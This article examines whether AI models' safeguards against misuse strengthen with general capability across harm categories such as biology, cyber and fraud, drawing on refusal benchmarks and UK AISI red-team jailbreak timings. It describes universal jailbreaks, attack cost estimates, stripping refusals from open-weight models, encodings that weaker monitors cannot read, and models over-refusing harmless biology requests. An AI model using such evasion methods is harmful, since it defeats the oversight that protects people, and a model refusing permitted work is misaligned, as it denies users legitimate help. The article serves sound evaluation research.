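# Safeguard strength and general model capability across harm categories

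## What capability, safeguards and harm categories mean, and how each is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can help with both legitimate work and crime, often using the same skills. The companies that run them therefore add safeguards, which are technical measures to stop a model from giving harmful help. The models also keep getting better at science, programming and long tasks. If next year's model is much more capable than this year's, will it also be harder to misuse, and will that improvement be the same for biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud?

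If safeguards get stronger as models become more capable, ordinary progress will bring protection with it. Otherwise, somebody has to build the protection separately, choose which harms it should cover, and pay for it. Finding out which is true requires a measure of capability, a measure of how well safeguards work, and a way to sort harms into categories. All three are less reliable than the single numbers in headlines suggest.

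### The layers of safeguard

The innermost layer is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. It can in principle cover anything the model recognises as harmful, so one might expect general intelligence to help most at this layer. Developers can still concentrate the training on chosen topics.

Classifiers are a layer around the model that screens requests or answers and can block them. Each classifier is either a separate model or a small probe that reads the main model's internal activity. Developers can target this layer very narrowly. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of four leading models by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, counted requests that the provider's system blocks before the model generates an answer (API-level refusals). For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system blocked at least 97% of undisguised biological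 requests and no undisguised cyber requests.

The outermost layer works on users and over time. Providers monitor traffic, ban malicious users, and look for attacks that are spreading online so that they can repair the weakness. An alert can be specific to one kind of harm, though a closed account loses everything at once. All the outer layers also depend on the provider running the model. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, users can switch off the classifiers and cheaply strip out the trained refusals, as AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains. (AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models.)

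A company might guard one harm category, or domain, more heavily than another because its harms are more severe. AISI adds that a category with few benign uses is easier to defend without making the product less useful. Cyber work is highly dual-use, since someone asking for a flaw in code may be responsible for fixing it. A strict filter there produces over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests.

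Harm categories are conventions, and each study defines its own. Timm and colleagues use five (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, cyber), which leaves out fraud. The boundaries of these categories are also unclear. The outside experts who reviewed the test requests agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where a procedure can have an ordinary industrial purpose and the requester's intent is hard to infer.

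### Three measures of robustness

Robustness is how well safeguards hold against people trying to get past them. An input that gets past them is a jailbreak, and red-teaming is the authorised search for jailbreaks.

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, on which the safeguards fail. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rate can change greatly depending on which of these is counted. If one try at a request succeeds with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The paper describes a published comparison that allowed one method a single try per request and another method 392. At p = 0.01, the same system would have a success rate of 1% with one try per request and 98% if any of 392 tries could count as a success.

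The choice of test prompts affects measured safeguard strength as much as the way responses are counted. In one widely cited test set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, models answered 80 to 94% of those in some categories without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that one in the adult-content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten under political activities, they judged one to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. A category can therefore look poorly safeguarded because many of its test prompts don't need to be refused.

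Then somebody, usually another language model, has to judge whether each answer counts as a success. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes the judge catches and FPR the share of failures it wrongly flags. Take two systems that both truly fail half the time. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 on the first system reports 60%. If its rates on the second system's answers are 0.76 and 0.16, it reports 46%, although it is right 80% of the time on both. The same distortion can arise between harm categories. When Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels, it had missed 33% of the real jailbreaks in biology and 11% in cyber. Those shares rest on about 50 cases each, but they would make biology look better defended than it is.

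Even when every response is judged correctly, an attack's success rate doesn't measure the effort it took. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models, one that complies on the first attempt and another that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. The success rate is 100% for both. Classical computer security has long used a measure called the work factor, which is the computation an adversary needs to breach a system. The paper applies this idea by counting the arithmetic operations each attack uses. The number of operations needed to break a single model varied by up to about five times from one harm category to another.

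AISI measures effort in expert time. Its red-teamers record how long they need to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable one that works across most harmful requests in a category. To count, the attack must extract forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would give it. Time is easy to grasp and comes closer to what a real attacker faces, but *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the AISI researcher whose team does this work, calls it "a pretty rough metric". The time depends on who is attacking and what they already know; the team broke one system in ten minutes because it already had a public attack that worked. Attackers also improve from year to year, so five hours in 2025 and five hours in 2026 need not mean equally strong defences. Expert times are also a poor guide to how long novices would need, which is presumably far longer.

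The third measure is money. Timm and colleagues estimate what an attacker would spend, on average, before finding one universal jailbreak, which for them means one that works on at least 75% of a domain's requests. Roughly,

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before one works × attempts per candidate.

The imagined attacker saves money by first testing each candidate attack on eight requests. Only attacks that succeed on at least half go on to a fuller test of about a hundred. The formula also discounts near-duplicate attacks, because ten versions of one trick amount to roughly one weakness, and a model with ten unrelated weaknesses costs less to break. If no candidate works, the formula gives no finite price, so Timm and colleagues report a lower bound.

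The dollar figures are less exact than they look. For the two models whose safeguards broke, an attacker who skips the screening step pays a median of five to nine times as much, but the models' ranking stays the same. The pool of candidate attacks excludes those that adapt to the target's responses, which are often stronger. The price also assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) therefore describes the figures as a measure of how hard an attack is to find and warns against reading them as a market price. The testers also did not check whether the answers they extracted were accurate.

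### Capability scores, r and R²

General capability is how well a model does across demanding tasks. Researchers often use GPQA as a proxy for it. GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and GPQA Diamond is a hard subset of it. Davies uses GPQA but calls it flawed, and a science test is only an indirect guide to whether a model can detect a scam. A combined index pools many benchmarks into one number, so it depends less on any one subject but is harder to interpret.

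To ask whether capability and robustness go together, researchers plot one against the other and compute a correlation. Here are five invented models.

| Model | Capability score | Attacks resisted (%) | Best straight line's estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 64 |
| B | 50 | 80 | 67 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 90 | 73 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 76 |

The correlation r measures how closely the points follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. The averages are 60 for capability and 70 for resistance. Each model's difference from the capability average is multiplied by its difference from the resistance average. Model A gives (−20) × (−10) = 200, and the five products add up to 300. The squared differences add up to 1,000 for capability and 1,000 for resistance. Dividing 300 by the square root of 1,000 × 1,000 gives r = 0.3. If the same five resistance figures had risen in step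 with capability, from 50 for A to 90 for E, r would be exactly 1.

Squaring r gives R², here 0.09, which is the share of the variation in resistance that the line accounts for. The squared distances of the actual figures from their average add up to 1,000, while those of the line's estimates add up to only 90, or 9% as much. The other 91% is scatter that capability does not account for, such as model C doing worse than the weaker model B. AISI's much-quoted R² of 0.097, from a 2025 attack competition, indicates about as loose a fit as this one.

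R² drops the sign of a correlation, and the sign's meaning depends on whether a study plots resistance or attack success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which covers a later competition, reports r = −0.31 between GPQA Diamond and attack success, so attacks succeeded slightly less often against the more capable models. The paper also gives p = 0.3, which means that if the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still occur by chance about three times in ten. With only five models, as in the table, a correlation of 0.3 or stronger would occur by chance about six times in ten. R² also doesn't measure how steep the line is. If the points lie close to a line that barely rises, capability predicts resistance very well, but more capable models are hardly more resistant.

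### The hypothesis and the reasons on each side

The hypothesis is that general capability makes a system harder to misuse in every harm category, even without additional safeguards. Davies recalls that when he entered the field, people expected that slightly smarter models would understand the situation too well to be talked into anything. This is plausible because many jailbreaks disguise a harmful request as something else, and a model that understands text better should recognize more of these disguises.

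There is some reason to doubt that systems fail because they don't recognise harmful requests. Timm and colleagues asked four models to label each of 360 undisguised requests as harmful or safe. The result was "harmful" in 1,439 of 1,440 cases, counting those where the model or provider refused to do the labelling. Two of the four models still had many universal jailbreaks, so they complied with altered versions of requests they could recognise as harmful in plain form. Recognising harm in a plain request is evidently not enough to prevent compliance, but the hypothesis could still hold, because a more capable model might also see through the alterations.

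Capability can also help the attacker. AISI points out that an attacker might converse with a strong model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model cannot interpret, if the developer has not improved the monitor as well. Consistent with this, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not.

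The paper's main result concerns what happens after safeguards fail. Jailbreaks tend to make a model worse at its task, because following the jailbreak's disguise takes up some of its ability. Across 28 jailbreaks and five science benchmarks, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost only 7.7%. So the stronger model starts with more capability and keeps a larger share of it when jailbroken. A model could therefore become somewhat harder to jailbreak and still be more dangerous once jailbroken, though this is not evidence that stronger models are easier to jailbreak.

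*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) found that attacks on AI agents, models that carry out tasks with some independence, succeeded more often when the models were better at producing travel plans, articles and code. This may only reflect competence, since an agent that is good at carrying out plans will also be good at carrying out harmful ones.

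The rival explanation, according to AISI, is that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources that developers put into building, testing and deploying them. If that is right, protection should be uneven across harm categories, because developers choose which categories to prioritize.

### Newer, more capable, and safer because more capable

Three different claims tend to travel together in this debate, and evidence for one often gets used for another.

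The weakest claim is that newer models resist attacks better. AISI timed attacks on two systems released six months apart, and the expert effort required rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours. Both tests concerned biological misuse, where the progress followed the addition of new layers of safeguards. The release dates alone therefore don't show whether the gain came from a more capable model or from stronger safeguards. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the source of the R² of 0.097, plots robustness against release date and against capability, and finds limited progress in both plots.

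The claim that more capable models resist misuse better is about a correlation, and a correlation across companies also reflects other differences between them. A rich developer may produce both the best model and the best classifiers, so capability and safeguard strength would rise together without either causing the other. A capable model from a company that spends little on safeguards would instead hide a real benefit of capability.

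Showing that capability causes resistance would require varying capability while holding safeguards fixed, which nobody outside the companies can quite do. Comparing models from one developer comes closest. In the later competition, attacks succeeded on 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, the order expected if capability causes resistance. But models from the same developer may differ in safety training, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* concludes that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its raw capability. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead hold a model's size fixed and vary its training. In the 8-billion-parameter family they tested, the version from the second of four training stages took more computation to break than the finished model.

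## How often models refuse, by harm category

The simplest test of refusal training is to send a model undisguised harmful requests and count how many it declines in each category. The result sets an upper limit on protection, because an attacker needs no jailbreak for requests the model already answers. It doesn't measure robustness, because the requests aren't designed to get past the safeguards.

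### Sixteen models, fourteen categories

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, ran one of the broadest recent comparisons. They sent 200 prompts to 12 models, testing four of them both with and without a reasoning mode, for 16 configurations in total. They took 132 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a 2024 test set, and 68 from logs of real people talking to chatbots. Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3 sorted the prompts into 14 categories, and the researchers kept only those it labelled unsafe.

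OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged each answer by its content, so an answer that included a refusal but still supplied the requested text counted as compliance. Its judgments matched the labels on 95 of 100 answers that two of the researchers had labelled by hand.

The models declined in 77% of cases and complied fully or partly in 21%. In most of the remainder, the provider's system blocked the request. The refusal rate was 95% for violent crimes, 92% for sex-related crimes and 91% for suicide and self-harm. It was lowest, at 47%, for "specialized advice" (medical, legal and financial questions). The table shows how often six of the models declined, as a percentage of judged answers.

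| Category | GPT-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4.20 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 100 | 100 | 92 | 92 | 100 | 85 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 100 | 93 | 79 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Non-violent crimes | 90 | 90 | 70 | 90 | 100 | 50 |
| Code interpreter abuse | 80 | 90 | 50 | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 88 | 88 | 46 | 62 | 92 | 60 |
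| Indiscriminate weapons | 89 | 50 | 75 | 86 | 100 | 57 |
| Defamation | 83 | 92 | 17 | 83 | 83 | 42 |
| Specialized advice | 50 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| All 14 categories | 88 | 88 | 61 | 78 | 92 | 64 |

Each category has only 10 to 25 prompts, so a single prompt can change a model's refusal rate by as much as ten points. Pooling the models' results has limited benefit because they all answered the same few prompts. One or two odd prompts are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 95% versus 47%, but a single prompt may account for the difference between 80% and 90%.

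The judging is also incomplete. GPT-5.5 declined to classify a few answers. When Li and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.8 as a second judge, Anthropic's filters blocked 5 of the 100 test cases, all about malware, weapons or violent crime. Automated judges are therefore most likely to leave answers unclassified in the most severe categories.

More capable models did not consistently refuse more often. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the least capable models in the group, had the highest refusal rate at 92%, compared with 77% for Llama 3.1 70B. The smaller Qwen3 model also refused slightly more often than the larger one. OpenAI's rate rose from 79% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5, while Anthropic's fell from 85% for Sonnet 3.7 to 82% for Sonnet 4.6. Larger models may sometimes refuse less because they recognise that a prompt is less dangerous than it sounds. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals mostly repeated one stock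 sentence, which the researchers saw as a possible sign of cruder safety training.

### What an average hides

GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 both refused 88% overall, yet on indiscriminate weapons they refused 89% and 50%. An overall rate is a weighted average:

overall rate = sum over categories of (share of prompts in the category × refusal rate in the category).

A model's overall refusal rate can hide a much lower rate in one category. Suppose a test has 600 harmful requests, 100 in each of six categories. A model that refuses 70 of the 100 requests about fraud and every request in the other five categories has refused 570 of 600, or 95%. It answers 5% of harmful requests overall but 30% of those about fraud.

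The average also depends on how many fraud prompts the test contains, even if the model behaves the same way. If 20 of the 600 prompts concern fraud, and the model still refuses 70% of those and all of the others, its overall refusal rate is 594 of 600, or 99%. With 300 fraud prompts, it would be 85%.

Opus 4.6's 50% refusal rate for weapons, like the other category rates, leaves out API-level refusals, which FAR.AI's tests count. Anthropic's system blocked six of the 200 requests. Five of the ten weapons prompts got no help if none of the blocked requests were among them, and eight got no help if all six were, because the model would then have refused two of the remaining four.

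The averaging problem affects widely quoted scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives results from HELM Safety, which averages several safety tests. Most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98, too narrow a range to tell them apart. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined the tests separately and counted an answer as a pass only if two AI judges both gave it full marks. The pass rate was 92 to 94% on the easier refusal tests and 67% on HarmBench, another test in HELM Safety.

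A HarmBench score is an average across items from different harm categories. Of the 398 items in the audit, 100 concern copyright and 56 concern chemical or biological harm. A model would lose 25 points for failing every copyright item and 14 for failing every chemical or biological item.

### The ranking of categories depends on the prompts

*SORRY-Bench* (2024) found a similar pattern in models that are now out of date. Those models fulfilled only 9 to 11% of requests about harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, but 74 to 80% of requests for legal advice or for texts promoting a religion or an ethical belief. Li and colleagues also found in 2026 that models refused advice requests least often, but this is weak confirmation because all ten of their advice prompts came from *SORRY-Bench*.

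Child sexual exploitation ranks differently across tests, possibly because the prompts differ. It was among the most refused categories in SORRY-Bench and in *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tests models that read images as well as text. In the 2026 comparison, it was the ninth most refused of 14 categories, with an average refusal rate of about 77% across the 16 models. In that comparison, 17 of the 25 prompts came from real chat logs. Prompts written for a test may be more blatant than what users type, in which case part of the difference between categories comes from who wrote the prompts.

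Refusal rates for fraud also vary between studies. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), the share of harmful requests that models answered ranged from 37% for sexual content to 69% for fraud and other non-violent crime, with cyber at 57%. Yet 13 of the 16 models in the other study refused at least 70% of requests about non-violent crimes. The studies used different models and prompts, so neither figure is a general refusal rate for fraud.

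The same paper reports a test of whether classifiers make up for what refusal training misses. Depending on the category, four classifiers together flagged refused requests 1.13 to 1.88 times as often as answered ones. This may be partly because the model answered the milder requests. Even so, a developer can't assume that a general-purpose classifier will catch whatever the model lets through.

*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) found uneven refusals within single categories. Of 45 categories, its 22 models, also now outdated, refused hate speech most consistently, but their refusal rates varied widely among kinds of hate speech. Claude 3 Haiku refused most kinds of political persuasion but refused requests for political advertisements less often. Finer categories reveal more of these gaps, but each category's refusal rate is then based on fewer prompts.

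The AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, is much larger, with 24,000 prompts across 12 hazard categories. MLCommons keeps half of the prompts private for official tests, according to its *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*. A group of evaluator models flags answers that break the guidelines, and each system receives grades from Poor to Excellent, overall and for each hazard. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* cautions that a good grade means low risk relative to other available models.

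The grades are too coarse to show which hazards have the weakest safeguards. *AILuminate* (2025) reports that a result's margin of error can span several grades, and that the evaluators mislabel safe answers as unsafe much more often than the reverse. A poor grade is therefore less certain than a good one. The scoring also counts every unsafe answer under its prompt's category, even though a prompt about defamation can produce an answer that helps with another crime.

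MLCommons lists models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that qualified for its French-language results but were left out because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit them. If companies with weak safeguards are more likely to do this, the published grades make the industry's safeguards look stronger than they are.

In a pilot study in the AILuminate paper, commercial systems gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of prompts that combined an image with text, while open systems did so for up to 14%. Some open systems looked safe only because they misunderstood the request. A more capable successor that understood it could appear less safe even with the same safety training.

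### The same attack on 520 requests

Refusal under attack also varies by harm category. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept an attack fixed and varied the model's operational state, the condition that earlier context puts it in. They changed the state using ordinary system prompts, the standing instructions given before a conversation, none of which was meant to affect safety. For the test by harm category, they used 520 harmful requests and Llama-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023.

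In the default state the attack succeeded on 1.5% of the requests. In one of the five other states it succeeded on 54%. GPT-4o sorted the requests by harm, and the researchers counted how many in each category never succeeded in any state:

| Category | Requests | Never successful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist content | 12 | 67 |
| Child endangerment | 10 | 60 |
| Malicious software | 162 | 12 |

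Park and colleagues conclude that models resist more strongly in categories involving direct threats to human life, and suggest that safety training may make models more robust in some categories than in others. The two highest figures are based on eight of 12 requests and six of 10. If the requests were a random sample, the true share for terrorist content could be anywhere from about 39% to 86%. The range for malicious software is about 8% to 18%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two categories.

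Other explanations are possible. The judge counted an attack as successful only if the answer got 10 out of 10 for fully doing what was asked, so a vague answer counted as resistance. A small model may be vaguer about terrorism than about code. Results from one old model under one attack also can't show that current models have the same pattern.

### Why coverage might be uneven

One possible cause is the amount of training data for each category. Outsiders can rarely check this, because developers seldom publish those amounts. The little indirect evidence available doesn't support the number of examples alone as the explanation. The unsafe requests in the chat logs that Li and colleagues used were heavily concentrated in hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation. A developer who trained on similar traffic would have the most examples in those three categories, yet all three ranked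 in the lower half.

Unclear policy fits the results for advice better. Nearly everyone agrees that a model shouldn't help plan a murder, but it is much less obvious when a model should decline a legal question, and the best response may be a careful answer. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, found that among answers already labelled safe, the number of refusals varied with both the model and the category. Counting only refusals would miss the other safe answers.

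Legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones should lower a category's refusal rate, as AISI's point about dual-use work implies, while more severe potential harm raises it. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave several models a set of biological research prompts, including 12 harmless ones that it asked five times each. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of all the prompts and 91.7% of the harmless ones, while Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% overall. Many legitimate biology requests resemble harmful ones, so Opus 4.7's rate suggests that its developer accepts heavy over-refusal where it judges the possible harm to be extreme.

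A gap of 97 points is also hard to attribute to general capability. Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the same prompts in their basic form but 86.7% under one alternative framing. The model could evidently decline such requests, but whether it did depended on the framing.

The severity of a harm only partly explains how often models refuse. Violent crime and terrorism come near the top, as expected, but indiscriminate weapons came only tenth of 14 in Li and colleagues' ranking, below copyright and privacy. The small number of weapons prompts and the missing API-level refusals may partly explain this low rank.

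Finally, a low refusal rate can be what a developer wants. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test of 166 prompts in 32 categories that other leading models typically refuse. The developer, Nous Research, counted refusal as the right response in only three categories: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. In the other 29, a model scored higher by answering, which an ordinary refusal benchmark would count as a failure. Hermes 4 scored 57.1 with reasoning switched on, and GPT-5 scored 11.3.

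## The UK AI Security Institute's attack times by category and system

AISI's red-teamers try to defeat a system's safeguards and record how long it takes, whereas refusal tests mostly use plain requests. In one case they timed attacks on a single model in different harm categories, which kept general capability constant.

### How the institute tests a system

The red team poses as attackers, usually with the developer's cooperation. Davies says the team has worked with most of the leading companies over two years. It tested ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 with OpenAI, and worked with Anthropic on its constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations for chosen kinds of harm. The team reports the jailbreaks it finds, and the company tries to fix them. AISI also notes that it sometimes tests a version before release, or one with different safeguards from the public version, so a published attack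 time may describe a system that no customer ever used.

The team looks for universal jailbreaks because a harmful project takes many exchanges with a model. Getting a chatbot to produce one offensive sentence is much easier and shows little about whether it would help with a long technical process. The accuracy requirement excludes jailbreaks that get the model to comply but leave it too impaired to be useful. Jailbreaks that meet it can still produce wrong answers, since a similar model without safeguards can also be wrong. AISI adds that a high compliance rate doesn't show whether a novice could use the information.

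AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. This makes the systems easier to compare, because each successful search shows how long the jailbreak took to find, not just a lower bound on that time.

### The attack times of 2025

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* and Davies's talk, both from December 2025, compare three pairs of attack times. The ratios in the last two rows come from dividing the rounded times.

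| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date: two systems, six months apart, both attacked on biology | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Harm category: one model | About 10 minutes (other categories) | About 5 hours (biology) | About 30 |
| Provider: two recent models, both attacked on biology | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |

To break the newer system in the first comparison, the red-teamers had to develop a new universal jailbreak. It worked about as well as the public attack that had broken the older system. AISI's examples of added safeguards include Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Companies also put more work into finding and quickly fixing universal jailbreaks.

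The comparison between categories is more useful for judging the effect of capability. The same model took five hours to break on biology and ten minutes on other harms, so general capability cannot explain the 30-fold difference. Davies attributes it to the company's dedicated work on a subset of misuse requests.

Greater capability might still have raised both times, with the biology safeguards then adding more on top. But the model with strong biology safeguards, presumably a fairly recent one, took about ten minutes to break on other harms, the same time the older system in the first comparison took on biology. If capability alone made models much harder to break, one would expect the less protected categories to take longer by now. This is only weak evidence, because the times are rounded and the categories differ.

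Davies did not list the "other harmful categories", so the ten minutes can't be assigned to fraud, cyber or any other single harm. The biology testing also covered only requests that the safeguards were meant to stop. He thinks uneven safeguards across categories explain why public reports about the same model conflict. A company can accurately describe a new model as very robust on biology while people online get toxic output from it soon after release.

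The difference between providers shows that a recent frontier model doesn't necessarily have strong safeguards. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. AISI doesn't name the two models in its comparison or give their capability scores, so outsiders can't check whether the one that took longer to jailbreak was also more capable.

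Coverage is also uneven within categories. AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak, even in an otherwise guarded category. Five hours is the time needed for an attack that works across most of the category, but a person who wanted only one of the poorly covered answers could have had it immediately.

### Open-weight models

AISI broke the safeguards of open-weight models very quickly, in times similar to those for the less protected providers and categories. The written summary published with Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems, though he did not give that figure in the talk. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing which closed system is the comparison, since attack times for closed systems ranged from ten minutes to over seven hours.

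Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't fix a weakness in their copies. Looser access to closed models can create similar problems. AISI gives the examples of services that let customers train a model further and interfaces that lack some of the usual safeguards.

One possible remedy is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns the harmful skill. In 2025 AISI described the evidence for this filtering as early and said its precision was unclear. By October 2026 AISI had tested it on open-weight protein models, which are specialised biological tools, and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if a user trains the model further. Filtering also covers only the subjects that a developer chooses to filter.

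### Why the times differ so much

AISI's first explanation for the gap between categories is that some safeguards cover only one category. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model, describes an example. A fast classifier first decides whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model checks the content against a detailed list of threats and blocks high-risk answers. A conversation about ordinary fraud should never reach the second check, so it would be subject only to the model's refusal training and any other monitoring.

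AISI's second explanation is that dual-use categories are harder to guard. OpenAI's cyber policy, for example, allows people to use GPT-5.6 to look for vulnerabilities in code but restricts long automated searches and the chaining of several vulnerabilities into an attack on a live system. On OpenAI's own difficult test cases, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology activity and 80.6% of high-risk cyber activity, so it missed almost four times as large a share in cyber. This difference is consistent with AISI's explanation, although harder cyber examples could account for some of it.

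AISI's broadest explanation for the differences in attack times is company effort, including each company's choice of which products get the best defences. AISI reports no strong evidence from its tests that more capable systems resist attacks better without added safeguards. The attack times are consistent with the effort explanation but can't establish it on their own, because AISI publishes no measure of each company's effort to compare them with. Readers have to rely partly on what the red team saw while working with the companies.

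The effort a developer puts into safeguards can also depend on the model's capability. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which activates a set of safeguards. It expanded its cyber safeguards because the model was better at cyber work than its predecessors. More capable models may therefore end up with stronger protection, but this comes from company policy and applies only in the categories the policy covers. If a developer has no threshold for fraud, its model can get much better at writing persuasive scams without triggering additional safeguards.

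### What "40 times" means

The roughly 40-fold figure comes from dividing seven hours by ten minutes, which gives 42. It compares two systems in one category, biological misuse, both attacked by AISI's red team. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes biological misuse as one of the most heavily defended domains and adds that the progress is "not universal". The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, uses less careful wording. It describes a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between "model generations", which could suggest successive versions of one product. AISI says only that they were two leading systems released six months apart.

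The ratio depends heavily on the shorter time. If the first attack had taken five minutes, the improvement would have been 84-fold, and with 20 minutes it would have been 21-fold. The absolute difference would have stayed close to seven hours in both cases. The team spent the actual ten minutes finding and applying a public attack, so we don't know how long they would have needed to invent one. If inventing one for the older system would have taken two hours, a developer could have raised the attack time 12-fold just by blocking the public attack.

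The team's growing skill has the opposite effect. If the red-teamers had improved by the time they tested the second system, they would have needed more than seven hours at their earlier skill level, and the real improvement was larger than 40-fold. There is no good way to work out which effect is bigger. AISI normally repeats each capability test ten times per model, but a team that has found a jailbreak can't repeat the search without already knowing the answer.

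A 40-fold increase in expert time is still a real improvement, because an attacker who would give up after an hour could break the first system but probably not the second. The increase doesn't mean that the second system gives 40 times fewer harmful answers, since the finished attacks performed similarly, or that misuse became 40 times less likely. A determined group can spend seven hours on an attack, and it needs to do so only once, because a universal jailbreak keeps working, and can be shared, until the provider detects and blocks it.

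The 40-fold difference between the two systems is also not a rate of progress. If attack times rose 40-fold every six months, the next system would take 280 hours to attack and the one after that more than a year of continuous work. AISI has tested over 30 frontier systems and warns that progress on safeguards can look rapid or very muted depending on the systems and categories measured. Because the models are anonymous, outsiders can't plot the times against capability or see how typical the two systems were.

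### Cyber attack times in 2026

As of late October 2026, AISI had not listed a second *Frontier AI Trends Report* among its publications. The newer attack times come mainly from OpenAI's descriptions of AISI's tests of OpenAI's cyber safeguards.

For GPT-5.5, AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many steps. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it took six hours of expert work to develop. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report, also gives about six hours for the newest ChatGPT, presumably from the same test. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it provided kept AISI from verifying the final ones. The six-hour figure therefore applies to earlier safeguards,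 and the strength of those OpenAI released is unknown.

GPT-5.6 followed in July 2026. AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of attack and repair, and AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they appeared to leave the model's cyber skills intact. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks before launch. AISI expects further testing to turn up similar ones.

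These hours aren't directly comparable with the six hours for GPT-5.5. AISI could read the exact policy and the monitoring model's reasoning, and see the classifiers' decisions in real time. Real attackers have none of this access and would presumably need longer. The results do show that OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used over 700,000 GPU-hours, was not enough to remove the weaknesses. The best jailbreak from that search initially succeeded on 10% of a set of cyber tasks. It succeeded on none after repairs, but that result applies only to this one attack.

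The gap between biology and other categories has probably narrowed for cyber on OpenAI's models. The six-hour cyber time for GPT-5.5 is within the range of the longer biology times from 2025 and far above the ten minutes that Davies gave for harms outside biology. But nobody has published an AISI cyber time for an earlier OpenAI model, so the starting point is uncertain, or an AISI biology time for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6, so the current gap is unknown. If biology now takes 60 hours, cyber safeguards have improved greatly but still take only a tenth as long to break.

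Other expert testers attacked GPT-5.5's biology safeguards and, with sustained effort, got the model itself to fail. OpenAI says that its monitoring system identified the important jailbreaks and that the launch version blocked all the verified severe ones. It reports the same final result for outside testers' attacks on the cyber safeguards. OpenAI doesn't say how long either set of attacks took, and blocking every known jailbreak is a lower standard than withstanding a new search for jailbreaks. According to the Indian Express article, AISI's red team was still extracting biological weapons information from an unnamed chatbot in 2026, but the article doesn't say how long this took.

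In OpenAI's refusal tests, the share of safe responses on difficult cyber conversations drawn from real use rose from 92.8% for GPT-5.5 to 98.1% for the main GPT-5.6 model. On severe biology requests, it fell slightly, from 95.8% to 94.3%. If greater capability generally made responses safer, both should have improved. The tests leave out the classifiers, so they don't show that the whole system became weaker on biology.

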